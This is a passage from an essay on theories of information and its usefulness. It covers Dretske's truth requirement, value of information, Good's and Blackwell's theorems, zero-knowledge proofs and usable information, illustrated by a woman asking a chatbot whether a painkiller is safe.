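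In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) reply that a text can lose its original information and still contain as much information as before. If someone replaced every truth in a chemistry manuscript with an equally informative truth about biology, the information about chemistry would be gone, even though every sentence would still be true. Replacing the truths with falsehoods also destroys the original information, and the replacement is worth less to anyone who wants knowledge. This reply seems sufficient because it explains the loss without denying that the false sentences are information.

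The truth requirement also creates a puzzle. In *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, Ferguson constructs statements that theories with this requirement, such as Dretske's and Floridi's, must class as both conveying and not conveying information.

### Is the requirement too strict?

Suppes objects in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske, that a probability of 1 belongs to an idealised world. An office that knows only the travel plans of a lawyer on holiday still has information about where he is. Physicists expect their particle counters to miss some particles and to register others that were not there, but it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information.

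Dretske wrote that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answers that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. Scientists have developed a theory of measurement error since the eighteenth century because some errors persist despite every effort and have no identifiable cause. Such errors are hard to treat as failures of channel conditions. Suppes is also untroubled by the xerox principle. Information decays as people pass it on, and he thinks a theory should allow for that. In the example of the friend and the chatbot, it falls from 0.531 bits to 0.320.

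*Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?* (Rogers, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion from physics. In classical physics, only a completely isolated system follows laws without exception. But any one state of such a system fixes all the others, so no open possibilities remain for a signal to settle. Contact with the surroundings creates such possibilities but also adds some uncertainty.

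Scarantino and Piccinini argue that a theory of information should fit the sciences that use the concept. They divide information into two kinds, following the philosopher Paul Grice's division of meaning. Spots carry *natural* information about measles because the two reliably go together. Three rings of a bus's bell carry *nonnatural* information that the bus is full, because a convention gives them that meaning.

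Natural correlations are rarely perfect. A ringing doorbell usually means a visitor, but sometimes children have rung it and run away. Scarantino and Piccinini say that even then the bell carries the natural information that a visitor is probably at the door, which is why people open it.

Nonnatural information can be false, as when a driver rings three times to signal a full bus but the bus is almost empty. Psychologists study how people come to believe false information, and computers process false data the same way as true data. A computer can also use the same string of digits as data or as an instruction, and instructions are neither true nor false. Scarantino and Piccinini conclude that requiring information to be true would force psychology and computer science to redescribe much of their subject matter for no benefit.

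They agree with Dretske that a signal carries natural information that there is a visitor only if there is one. So part of the dispute is about which use of "information" matters most, since Dretske's suits a theory of knowledge and theirs suits an explanation of behaviour. The chatbot's "yes" means that the painkiller is safe, and it means this even if the painkiller is dangerous. If the chatbot is usually right, its "yes" also carries natural information that the painkiller is probably safe.

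### Truth that the receiver cannot see

The truth requirement poses a practical problem for the woman with the headache. Suppose a thousand people in her position each get an answer from a source with q = 0.9. On Floridi's definition, about 900 of them receive information and about 100 do not. A pharmacist could identify the two groups the next morning, but that night a right "yes" looks the same as a wrong one, and everyone who got a "yes" with the same background knowledge has the same reason to act on it.

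Floridi's measure of how informative a true message is has the same limitation. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026) explains that the score is 1 minus the square of the distance between the message and the situation it describes. A perfectly accurate description therefore scores 1, and "it is either safe or not safe" scores 0. To calculate the score, the woman would already need to know the fact she is asking about.

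Dretske's stricter test does not help her choose between fallible sources either. A source with q = 0.9 and a coin both fail it, since neither ever raises the probability to 1, but she would be foolish to treat them alike. To explain why the first is better, Dretske would have to return to the correlation view by appealing to information *about* the painkiller, which comes in degrees.

Defenders of Dretske can reply that the objection depends on confusing having information with knowing that one has it. On his *externalist* theory, whether someone knows something can depend on facts outside their awareness. Jäger (2004) explains in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* that Dretske rejects the principle that people who know something must know that they know it. Someone can see that there is beer in the fridge without any information about whether their eyesight is reliable. If the woman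 had to check the chatbot before she could learn from it, she would presumably have to check whatever she used to check it, and so on without end.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that unchecked messages cannot inform. But it does not help the woman decide whether to rely on this one, and Jäger's main objection to Dretske shows why she cannot decide that from the chatbot's "yes" alone. If a signal gives a fact a probability of 1, it also gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows from the fact. A glimpse of a friend would then carry the information that there is a material world, which Jäger and Dretske both think is impossible. By the same reasoning, if "yes" carries the information that the painkiller is safe, it also guarantees that the chatbot has not made a mistake this time, even though the chatbot would have given the same "yes" if it had made one.

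A defender could treat the chatbot's soundness as a channel condition, so that its probability was already 1 before the answer arrived and the answer could not raise it. But then the woman is assuming that the chatbot is sound, and the theory gives no criterion for when she is entitled to assume it. Two drivers may both see their fuel gauges at half, when one gauge works and the other stuck there last week. Only the driver with the working gauge knows that she has fuel, but with nothing else to go on, both have the same reason to stop at the next petrol station.

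## The view that a message is useful if it improves decisions

Both drivers should stop for petrol because running out would be far worse for them than stopping. Decision theorists use this kind of comparison to judge messages, and they call a message useful if the receiver can expect to choose better with it than without it. The message does not have to make anything certain, and the receiver does not have to know that it is true.

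### What a message is worth

The engineer Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966 with the example of a company bidding for a construction contract. To find out what it would be worth to know its rivals' lowest bid, the company calculates the profit it can expect if it learns that bid before choosing its own, and subtracts the profit it can expect if it bids without knowing.

The same subtraction works for any message. Let u(a, x) be the receiver's payoff if she chooses act a and the true answer is x. The *value of information* of a message Y is

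V = Σ P(y) maxₐ E[u(a, X) | y] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

The sum is what she can expect if she waits for the message and then picks the best act. The term after the minus sign is what she can expect if she picks an act now.

Suppose the woman with the headache would gain 1 by taking the painkiller if it is safe and lose 9 if it is not. Not taking it gives her 0. If p is her probability that it is safe, taking it gives her p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average, so she should take it only if p is above 0.9.

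With a prior of 0.5, she would leave the tablet. If she asks a source with q = 0.9, a "no" lowers p to 0.1, and she still leaves it. A "yes" raises p to 0.9, where taking the tablet gives her exactly 0 on average, the same as leaving it. The answer carries 0.531 bits but doesn't improve her expected outcome.

Another source answers "yes" half the time when the painkiller is safe, and otherwise stays silent. She gets a "yes" a quarter of the time, and can then take the tablet without risk, gaining 1. Silence lowers p to 1/3, so she does nothing. This source is worth 0.25 to her, although it carries fewer bits. Silence leaves h(1/3) = 0.918 bits of uncertainty and occurs three-quarters of the time, so the source carries 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits.

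The difference comes from false alarms, here "yes" answers about dangerous painkillers. In 1,000 such questions, the source with q = 0.9 answers "yes" to 450 of the 500 safe painkillers and 50 of the 500 dangerous ones. If she took the tablet after every "yes", she would gain 450 and lose 50 × 9 = 450. The half-silent source gives 250 right "yes" answers and no false alarms. It also misses 250 safe painkillers, but each miss loses her only the 1 she would have gained, while a false alarm loses her 9. If a source answers "yes" to a share s of safe painkillers and a share f of dangerous ones, acting on every "yes" gives her 0.5s − 4.5f per question on average. With an even prior, swapping the source's rates of misses and false alarms would not change the mutual information.

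| Source | Prior | Bits | Value for this bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0 |
| q = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.25 |
| "Yes" for half of safe painkillers, otherwise silent | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.25 |
| "No" for half of dangerous painkillers, otherwise silent | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.72 |

The bottom row shows the woman who was already 90% sure that the painkiller was safe. Over 1,000 questions, acting on every "yes" gives her 810 − 90 = 720, and taking the tablet every time would give her 900 − 900 = 0. A "no" lowers her probability that the painkiller is safe to 0.5, which at these stakes is a clear reason not to take the tablet. The source gives her fewer bits than it gives someone with an even prior, but it is worth far more to her because she was on the verge of taking the tablet.

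### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that none could be. If a message is free, a receiver who updates her probabilities correctly never expects to do worse by getting it before she chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, discusses two forerunners of the proof, an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

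Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short version of the argument. Let g(y, a) be the probability of message y multiplied by the expected payoff of act a given y. A receiver who chooses now must pick the same act for every message, so the most she can expect is maxₐ Σ g(y, a). If she waits for the message, she can pick a different act for each one, and the most she can expect is Σ maxₐ g(y, a). Waiting cannot be worse, because she could still pick the same act every time. It is better if some message would make her strictly prefer a different act from the one she would choose now.

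Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. The proof assumes, among other things, that getting the message does not affect the facts or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up.

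The receiver must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people have good reasons to doubt that they will update correctly, and that such doubts can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the woman asks a source with q = 0.8. A "yes" should raise p to only 0.8, so she should leave the tablet in the packet. But she is tired and in pain, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a "yes" would make her feel certain and take it. That would leave her 1 worse off on average. Since she expects a "yes" half the time, asking would leave her 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 worse off on average, so she would do better not to ask.

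Skyrms shows that, apart from this, the theorem requires only that the receiver regard the coming change in her beliefs as learning. For example, she must now expect a claim to be true in 90% of the cases in which she would end up 90% sure of it. The theorem holds even if she cannot put what she learns into words, as when she simply thinks harder about a problem.

The theorem also depends on how she evaluates acts. Skyrms shows that it fails in *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good the news of her choosing it would be. He uses a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the experimenter offers a look inside first, an evidential decision theorist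 will refuse, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The woman with the headache can ignore this exception, since her choice is not evidence about how the drugs interact.

An exception that may matter more to her applies when a receiver cannot give exact probabilities. Someone who knows little about a chatbot might say only that its reliability is between 0.6 and 0.95. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such receivers under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

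Even if all its assumptions hold, Good's theorem concerns only the value the receiver expects according to her own probabilities. Suppose the woman has an even prior and believes that q is 0.99. She calculates that the answer is worth 0.5 × 0.99 − 4.5 × 0.01 = 0.45. If q is actually 0.8, acting on every "yes" gives her 0.5 × 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.5 on average, and she would have done better to ignore the source. Kelly's overconfident gambler made the same mistake. The theorem therefore gives her a reason to listen to a source but doesn't protect her from believing it too much. A stronger condition called Total Trust concerns when she should prefer decisions based on the source's probabilities to decisions based on her own. Experiments are needed to find out whether people decide better with advice from AI systems.

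### Sources that are better for every decision

The value of information ranks sources for one decision at a time. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source is better than another for every decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an experiment as a set of probability distributions over what someone might observe, one for each way the world might be. A source fits this definition if we treat its messages as the observations.

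One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its messages from the other's messages using a random process that does not depend on the facts. For example, the answers that reached the woman through a friend who sometimes made mistakes were a garbling of the chatbot's answers.

Blackwell's theorem is that source A is at least as good as source B for every prior and every decision exactly when B is a garbling of A. A garbling cannot be better, because a receiver who has A can garble its messages herself and then do whatever she would have done with B. It is harder to prove that if no garbling of A reproduces B, then B is worth more for some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for questions with two possible answers. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a general proof that did not limit how many different messages a source could send.

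QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a quick way to rule out a garbling. The receiver's probability after a garbled message is always an average of her probabilities after the original messages. With an even prior, the source with q = 0.9 moves her to 0.9 or 0.1, and the half-silent source moves her to 1 or 1/3. Averaging 0.9 and 0.1 can't produce 1, and averaging 1 and 1/3 can't produce 0.1, so neither source is a garbling of the other. Each must therefore be better for some decision. The half-silent source is better for the painkiller. If the loss from a wrong "yes" were only 1, the source with q = 0.9 would be better, because it would be worth 0.4 and the half-silent one still 0.25.

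Most pairs of sources are like this, so the ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Garbling a source never increases the bits it carries, but a source with more bits need not be better for every decision. QuantEcon compares the half-silent source with its mirror image, which answers "no" for half of dangerous painkillers and otherwise stays silent. Both carry 0.311 bits. The receiver acts when p is above some threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the claim is true and losing t if it is false. At t = 0.2, the mirror image is worth 0.05 and the half-silent source is worth nothing. At t = 0.6, the half-silent source is worth 0.10 and the mirror image only 0.05.

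When there are only two possible answers, Blackwell's 1953 paper shows that comparing two sources depends on two kinds of error, false alarms and missed true cases. A source is better for every decision if, whatever rate of false alarms the receiver accepts, it lets her miss no more true cases than the other source. The half-silent source has the advantage when she accepts no false alarms. If she accepts false alarms for 10% of dangerous painkillers, she can act on every "yes" from the source with q = 0.9 and miss only 10% of the safe ones. With the half-silent source, she could act on every "yes" and on a random tenth of the silences, but would still miss 45% of the safe ones.

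### When the receiver can pay to check

So far the woman could only act on the chatbot's answer or ignore it. Suppose she can also ring a night pharmacist who is always right, where c is the money and sleep she loses by ringing. She has an even prior and the chatbot has q = 0.8, so without the pharmacist its answer would be worth nothing to her. If she rings, she will take the tablet only if it is safe, which gives her p − c on average.

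1. Without the chatbot, p is 0.5. Ringing gives her 0.5 − c and doing nothing gives her 0, so she can expect max(0, 0.5 − c).
2. After a "yes", p is 0.8. Taking the tablet unchecked gives her 10 × 0.8 − 9 = −1, so she either rings or does nothing and can expect max(0, 0.8 − c).
3. After a "no", p is 0.2, and she can expect max(0, 0.2 − c).
4. Each answer comes half the time, so the chatbot adds 0.5 max(0, 0.8 − c) + 0.5 max(0, 0.2 − c) − max(0, 0.5 − c).

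If c is at most 0.2, she rings whatever the chatbot answers, and the expression equals (0.5 − c) − (0.5 − c) = 0. Between 0.2 and 0.5, she rings only after a "yes", and it equals 0.5c − 0.1. Between 0.5 and 0.8, she still rings only after a "yes", but without the chatbot she would not have rung at all, so it equals 0.4 − 0.5c. If c is 0.8 or more, she never rings, and it is 0 again. The chatbot adds the most, 0.15, at c = 0.5, where the two middle expressions are equal.

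| Cost of checking, c | Payoff without the chatbot | Payoff with it | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot is useful here although she never acts on its "yes" alone. For any reliability q between 0.5 and 0.9, its answer saves her calls that would probably end in a "no" when the cost of a call, c, is between 1 − q and 0.5. When c is between 0.5 and q, the answer picks out the cases in which a call is worth making. The answer adds most, (q − 0.5)/2, at c = 0.5, and nothing if c is at most 1 − q or at least q. The source with q = 0.9, whose answer was worth nothing on its own, therefore adds 0.2 at c = 0.5.

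### How bits limit value

Bits do not determine what a message is worth, but they do limit it. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that

V ≤ L √(I / 2)

Here L is the most that any act can lose, and I is the mutual information in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The proof has three steps. First, if a message changes the probability of any event by at most d, it changes the receiver's lowest expected loss by at most L × d. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds d by √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her new probabilities from her old ones. Third, the average of √(D/2) over messages is at most the square root of the average of D/2, and the average of D is the mutual information I.

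The bound can be close to the actual value. Suppose a receiver with an even prior must guess the answer to a question and loses 1 if she is wrong. A source with q = 0.6 carries 0.0201 nats, so it can be worth at most 0.1003, and it is actually worth 0.1. For q = 0.9, the bound is 0.429 and the value is 0.4. In the painkiller example, L is 9 and the bound for q = 0.9 is 3.86, but the answer is worth nothing. Even a source that was always right would be worth only 0.5. A message with very little information is therefore never worth much to someone whose losses are limited, but even a very informative one may be worth nothing.

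Tuisov also shows that choosing the message with more bits can be an arbitrarily bad policy. Suppose the woman can ask one question about her tablet and will get a perfect answer. She thinks it equally likely to taste of lemon or mint, and a wrong guess would mean a loss of 0.01. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that it is past its date, and a wrong guess about that would mean a loss of 1. The answer about the taste carries 1 bit and is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The answer about the date carries only 0.469 bits but is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is 20 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the loss from a wrong guess about the taste approaches zero.

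The value of a small improvement in a source can also be close to zero. QuantEcon describes a result by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that the value of information generally rises slowly at first as accuracy improves. Someone buying information may therefore buy none until the price falls far enough, then buy a substantial amount at once. In the painkiller example, any improvement between q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 is worth nothing to the woman, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth 0.25.

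### When usefulness and bits coincide

For some receivers, bits and usefulness are the same thing. Van Rooy, in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, sets out the conditions, following a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo. His example is a weather forecaster who has to announce a probability for each kind of weather. If people criticise forecasters more for missing a storm than for predicting one that never comes, a forecaster who wants to avoid criticism will exaggerate the chance of storms. A client who wants accurate forecasts can pay the forecaster by a rule that meets two conditions:

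- *Honesty*: the forecaster expects the highest reward from announcing the probabilities he actually holds.
- *Dependence on the actual outcome alone*: the reward depends only on what happened and the probability he gave it.

Bernardo showed that if there are more than two possible outcomes, the reward for outcome x must have the form A log r(x) + Bₓ, where r(x) is the announced probability, A is positive and Bₓ is any constant. An honest forecaster paid log₂ r(x) expects −H(X) before a message and, on average, −H(X|Y) after it. The message is therefore worth the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y). Van Rooy notes that this is closely related to Kelly's result about gambling.

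For a yes-or-no question, every rule meets the condition about the actual outcome, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". Other rules can therefore meet the condition and still reward honesty. One is to fine the forecaster the square of the difference between 1 and the probability he gave to the right answer. Under this rule, a source with q = 0.9 cuts the expected fine from 0.25 to 0.09, so it is worth 0.16 rather than 0.531.

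The woman's payoffs do not fit the conditions. She has to take the tablet or leave it, and taking it has the same consequences whether she was 91% or 99% sure. Bits suit someone who wants accurate probabilities, and in 1956 Lindley proposed a measure based on Shannon's for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Even with that goal, the choice of scoring rule matters. Pruss (2025) considers when one experiment is at least as good as another by every rule that rewards honesty, and finds that this leads back to Blackwell's ordering.

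Van Rooy also distinguishes two ways to value a single answer. Suppose the woman is 95% sure that the painkiller is safe, so she expects to gain 0.5 by taking it. A source with q = 0.9 then answers "no", which lowers her probability that it is safe to 0.679, and she decides not to take it. The first way compares this outcome with what she expected before the answer, and values the answer at −0.5. The second compares it with taking the painkiller as planned, which would now lose her 2.21 on average, and values the answer at 2.21. The second value can never be negative, even if the answer is bad news. Averaged over "yes" and "no", both comparisons value the source at 0.31.

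Weinberger's *pragmatic information* is another attempt to express usefulness in bits. It measures how far a message moves the receiver's probabilities. Weinberger applies it to someone deciding whether to pay $1 to play a slot machine that pays out $2 with an unknown probability. After w wins in T plays, the player estimates that probability as (w + 1)/(T + 2). If the first play she sees is a win, her estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is 0.082 bits of pragmatic information. If she has already seen 59 wins in 98 plays, another win raises it only from 0.6 to 0.604, or about 0.00005 bits. The Shannon entropy of a play stays the same, so pragmatic information better reflects how the results become less useful.

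Pragmatic information still measures a change in beliefs rather than the gain from acting on them. After 98 plays, one more result could not change the player's decision to play, so that result has zero value but nonzero pragmatic information. For the woman with an even prior, each answer from the source with q = 0.9 has 0.531 bits of pragmatic information but no value. Weinberger also assumes, "perhaps naively", that the new probabilities are better than the old ones, but a receiver who cannot check an answer cannot confirm this.

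### Decisions the receiver cannot foresee

To calculate the value of information, a receiver needs to know her possible acts and what is at stake in each, and often she does not. The woman may recall the chatbot's answer next month, when her father, who has a weaker heart, asks her about the same two drugs. A student does not know which facts from a pharmacology course will matter in twenty years. This is a serious objection to using the value of information to choose a general-purpose source.

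She can use Blackwell's ordering without knowing her future decisions, but it does not rank most pairs of sources. She could instead average each source's value over the decisions she might face. Suppose she will act when p is above a threshold t, with the payoffs in QuantEcon's example, and thinks every t between 0 and 1 equally likely. The source with q = 0.9, which was useless for the painkiller decision, is then worth 0.080 on average, almost twice the half-silent source's 0.042.

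For a yes-or-no question, a message's mutual information in bits is the sum of its value at every threshold t, weighted by 1 / [t(1 − t) ln 2]. The weights are largest near t = 0 and t = 1, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. This gives some reason to count bits when the stakes are unknown, but anyone who uses these weights is still guessing about future decisions, and the guess could be a poor one for a particular receiver.

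The receiver may not know what she will learn later either. Tuisov warns that an observation can be worth nothing if she must decide right after it, but still be valuable because of what it makes possible. For example, the woman could ask two sources with q = 0.9 whose errors are independent. Either answer alone is worth nothing to her. If both are "yes", which happens 41% of the time, her probability rises to 0.988, and the two together are worth 0.36.

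The objection matters less to someone who is about to act, like the woman, who has one decision to make tonight and knows roughly what she could gain or lose. It matters more to those who design a source for many people with different stakes, such as the makers of a chatbot. Blackwell's theorem gives them some guidance, because a plain "yes" or "no" is a garbling of an answer that also states its reliability. Suppose a chatbot has a reliability of 0.99 on half of all questions and 0.81 on the other half. If it gives only "yes" or "no", its overall reliability is 0.9 and its answers are worth nothing to the woman. If it also indicates which kind of question she has asked, she can act on the more reliable "yes" answers and ignore the others, and its answers are worth 0.225.

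## The view that a message is useful if it supplies what the receiver could not compute

The value of information, like Shannon's measures, assumes that the receiver has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Under that assumption, some very useful answers have zero value. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, give the example of Alice, who sends Bob the prime factors of a large number N that both of them can see. Only one set of primes multiplies to N, so N determines its factors X. The uncertainty H(X|N) is therefore zero before Alice sends anything, and her message cannot reduce it.

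Bob therefore learns nothing by Shannon's measure. But Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that the security of many online systems depends on how hard it is to find such factors. In RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the public key is based on the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can break the encryption.

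Theorems raise the same puzzle, because the axioms determine whether they are true. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The news carried no information by Shannon's measure, because the hypothesis followed from axioms mathematicians already accepted.

Goldreich and Petrank also describe the opposite case, in which Alice tosses a coin 1,000 times and sends Bob the results. He receives 1,000 bits, but he could have made an equally good list by tossing a coin himself.

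The puzzle about factors arises because the rules of probability require Bob to assign probability 1 to everything that follows from what he is certain of, even if he would need a million years to work it out. In effect, these rules describe a receiver with unlimited computing power, who would know the factors of N as soon as he saw it.

The woman with the headache may have a question of this kind. Suppose the leaflets for her two drugs contain the answer to whether she can take them together, but are forty pages long, in small print, and she is too tired to follow them. Given the leaflets, the answer has zero entropy, so the chatbot's "yes" adds 0 bits, but she would still be glad to have it.

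### Knowledge as what the receiver could not compute alone

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, pointed out that earlier theories of knowledge assumed that everyone had infinite computing power and dealt with events that only some people had witnessed, such as a coin toss. They wanted a theory for people with limited resources who study something in plain view, as physicists study nature. They proposed that a message conveys knowledge if it gives the receiver the result of a computation she could not perform herself. The receiver can toss coins and perform any computation whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

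To make this exact, they used a test with three parts:

1. The receiver's *view* is everything she sees during the exchange, including her own coin tosses. Since both sides may act at random, the view has a probability distribution.
2. A *simulator* is a fast program that tries to produce views with the same distribution, without any contact with the source.
3. A judge, who also has limited computing time, gets a view that is either real or simulated. If no such judge can do noticeably better than guessing which it is, the exchange conveyed no knowledge.

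Goldwasser and colleagues compare the receiver to a reporter who is thinking of phoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could produce the same conversations at a typewriter, there would be no point in calling.

Most proofs convey more than the truth of what they prove. For example, someone can prove that a map has a round trip through every town exactly once by showing the route, but this also reveals the route. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes *zero-knowledge* proofs, which convey the truth of a statement and nothing else that the receiver could not have computed.

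One of their proofs concerns squares. A number is a square modulo 77 if it leaves the same remainder as some whole number's square when divided by 77. For instance, 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23. When the modulus is very large and its factors are secret, nobody knows a fast way to tell in general whether a number is a square. Suppose the source knows the root, 10, and wants to convince the receiver that 23 is a square without revealing the root.

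1. The source picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The receiver tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the source sends 5, and she checks that 5² = 25. If it lands tails, the source sends 5 × 10 = 50, and she checks that 50² and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 36.

If 23 were not a square, the number sent in the first step and 23 times that number could not both be squares, so the source could meet at most one of the two requests. A source making a false claim therefore passes each round with probability at most one half, and passes twenty rounds with probability less than one in a million.

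The receiver could have written a convincing record of all this by herself. For heads, she picks 5 and writes down 25 as the first message. For tails, she picks 50 and works backwards to the first message that fits it, which is also 25. To imitate any receiver, including one who rigs the choice of heads or tails, the simulator guesses the choice in advance and restarts the round if the guess was wrong. It needs about two attempts per round and never uses the root.

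So the exchange does not help her find the root. It convinces her only because she knows she tossed the coin after the source sent 25. Someone else who read the record would have no reason to believe it.

The amount of knowledge an exchange conveys proved harder to define. In 1985 Goldwasser and colleagues measured it by how closely the best simulator could imitate the exchange, so that a simulator that succeeded half the time meant one bit. Goldreich and Petrank object that, by this measure, a source that reveals the whole route half the time and nothing otherwise conveys at most one bit, the same as a source that reveals only whether a route exists. On the definition they find most intuitive, an exchange conveys at most k bits if the receiver could compute just as much with help from another machine that sent her only k bits.

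By this measure, a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, however hard the question was. Goldreich and Petrank describe a source that gives the last binary digit of a square root modulo N, for any square the receiver chooses. One such answer is little help, but with as many answers as N has binary digits, the receiver can factor N.

### What a conversation is worth when computing has a cost

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, brought these ideas into decision theory. Their receiver chooses a program instead of an act, and her payoff depends on the program's output and the computing resources it uses. She can also be unsure about mathematics, which Halpern and Pass represent with "impossible" states of the world, such as one in which a prime number is composite.

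In one of their examples, a receiver sees a number and can say whether it is prime or pass. She wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If she cannot test the number and thinks both answers are equally likely, she will pass. If a source that is right with probability q = 0.9 gives her an answer, she can repeat it and expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $800. This is $799 more than she would get by passing, so the message is worth $799 to her even though the number she saw already determined the correct answer.

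In another of their examples, the message is about the combination to a safe, but the receiver wants the secret number inside. The number is between 1 and 1,000 and is worth $1,000,000 to her. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers her the first 20. These digits don't change the probability of any secret number, so by the usual calculation they are worth nothing. But they cut the number of combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million. If she has time to try that many, her expected gain rises from about 95 cents to $1,000,000.

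Halpern and Pass define the *value of conversation* as the highest utility the receiver can expect if she talks to the source, minus the highest she can expect alone, with both reduced to account for the computing she must do. Suppose she will win 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. She can expect to win 1 on her own. If a source will answer seven yes-or-no questions, she can keep halving the range until she finds the number, so the conversation is worth 99.

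A different informant multiplies two large primes and sends her the product. If she sends back the factors, the informant tells her the number. Otherwise, it ends the conversation. A receiver who could compute without effort would again gain 99. If the effort of factoring reduces her gain by c, the conversation is worth 99 − c, or nothing if c is more than 99. For large enough primes, the conversation is worth close to zero, even though the informant knows the number and would reveal it if she sent the factors.

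Halpern and Pass also proved a theorem about zero-knowledge proofs in which the receiver already knows that the statement is true and is certain about what every program will do. For her, taking part in the proof is worth no more than having a computer that is faster by a certain factor, because she could use that computer to run the simulator instead of talking to the source.

### Usable information

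Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the receiver's limits into the measure of information itself. Let V be the set of rules she is able to use for turning messages into probabilities. A rule f gives her the probabilities f[y] after message y, and f[∅] if she gets no message. With X as the true answer and Y as the message, as before:

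- *V-entropy* of X: H_V(X) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](X)], over all rules f in V. This is the lowest average surprisal she can achieve without the message.
- *Conditional V-entropy* of X given Y: H_V(X|Y) = min E[−log₂ f[Y](X)], over the same rules. This is the lowest she can achieve with it.
- *V-information* from Y to X: I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y). This is the usable information in the message.

V must include the option of ignoring the message, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the best one gives the true conditional probabilities, and V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

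The two measures differ in whether processing a message can increase them. In Shannon's theory, no operation on a message can increase its mutual information with anything else, a result called the *data processing inequality*. Xu and colleagues argue that this property suits the design of communication lines but not learning. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with an enemy's plans, but only the decrypted text helps someone who cannot break the code.

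The leaflets are a small example of this. Suppose the woman thinks the two possible answers are equally likely, can learn nothing from the forty pages herself, and asks a chatbot that has read them and is right nine times in ten.

| Message | Mutual information with the answer | Usable by the woman |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflets | 1 bit | 0 |
| The chatbot's "yes" or "no" | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

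The chatbot's errors lose 0.469 of the bits in the leaflets, but she can use all the bits that remain. Xu and colleagues describe such processing as creating usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, prefer to say that it makes existing information more usable. The second description seems to fit the chatbot better, since apart from its errors, its answer contains only what was in the leaflets.

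Unlike mutual information, which is always the same in both directions, V-information can be much greater in one direction than in the other. For example, it is easy to multiply two primes but hard to recover them from their product.

Xu and colleagues estimate V-information from a sample of messages paired with the true outcomes. They prove that the estimate gets closer to the real value as the sample grows, provided the set of rules is not too complex. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The calculation would have been impossible without these labels, which served as the true outcomes. For a small language model, the sentences carried 0.969 bits of usable information about the label, and the words that both sentences shared carried 0.289 bits on their own.

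The woman has the chatbot's answers but no such labels, so she cannot apply the formula. If she had learned the truth about 100 of its earlier answers, she could estimate its reliability to within a few percentage points, and the usable information in its answers to within about 0.1 bits.

The definition also assumes that the receiver uses the best rule available to her. Kelly's overconfident gambler, for example, got reports with plenty of usable information but lost money because he used the wrong rule.

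### Randomness and structure

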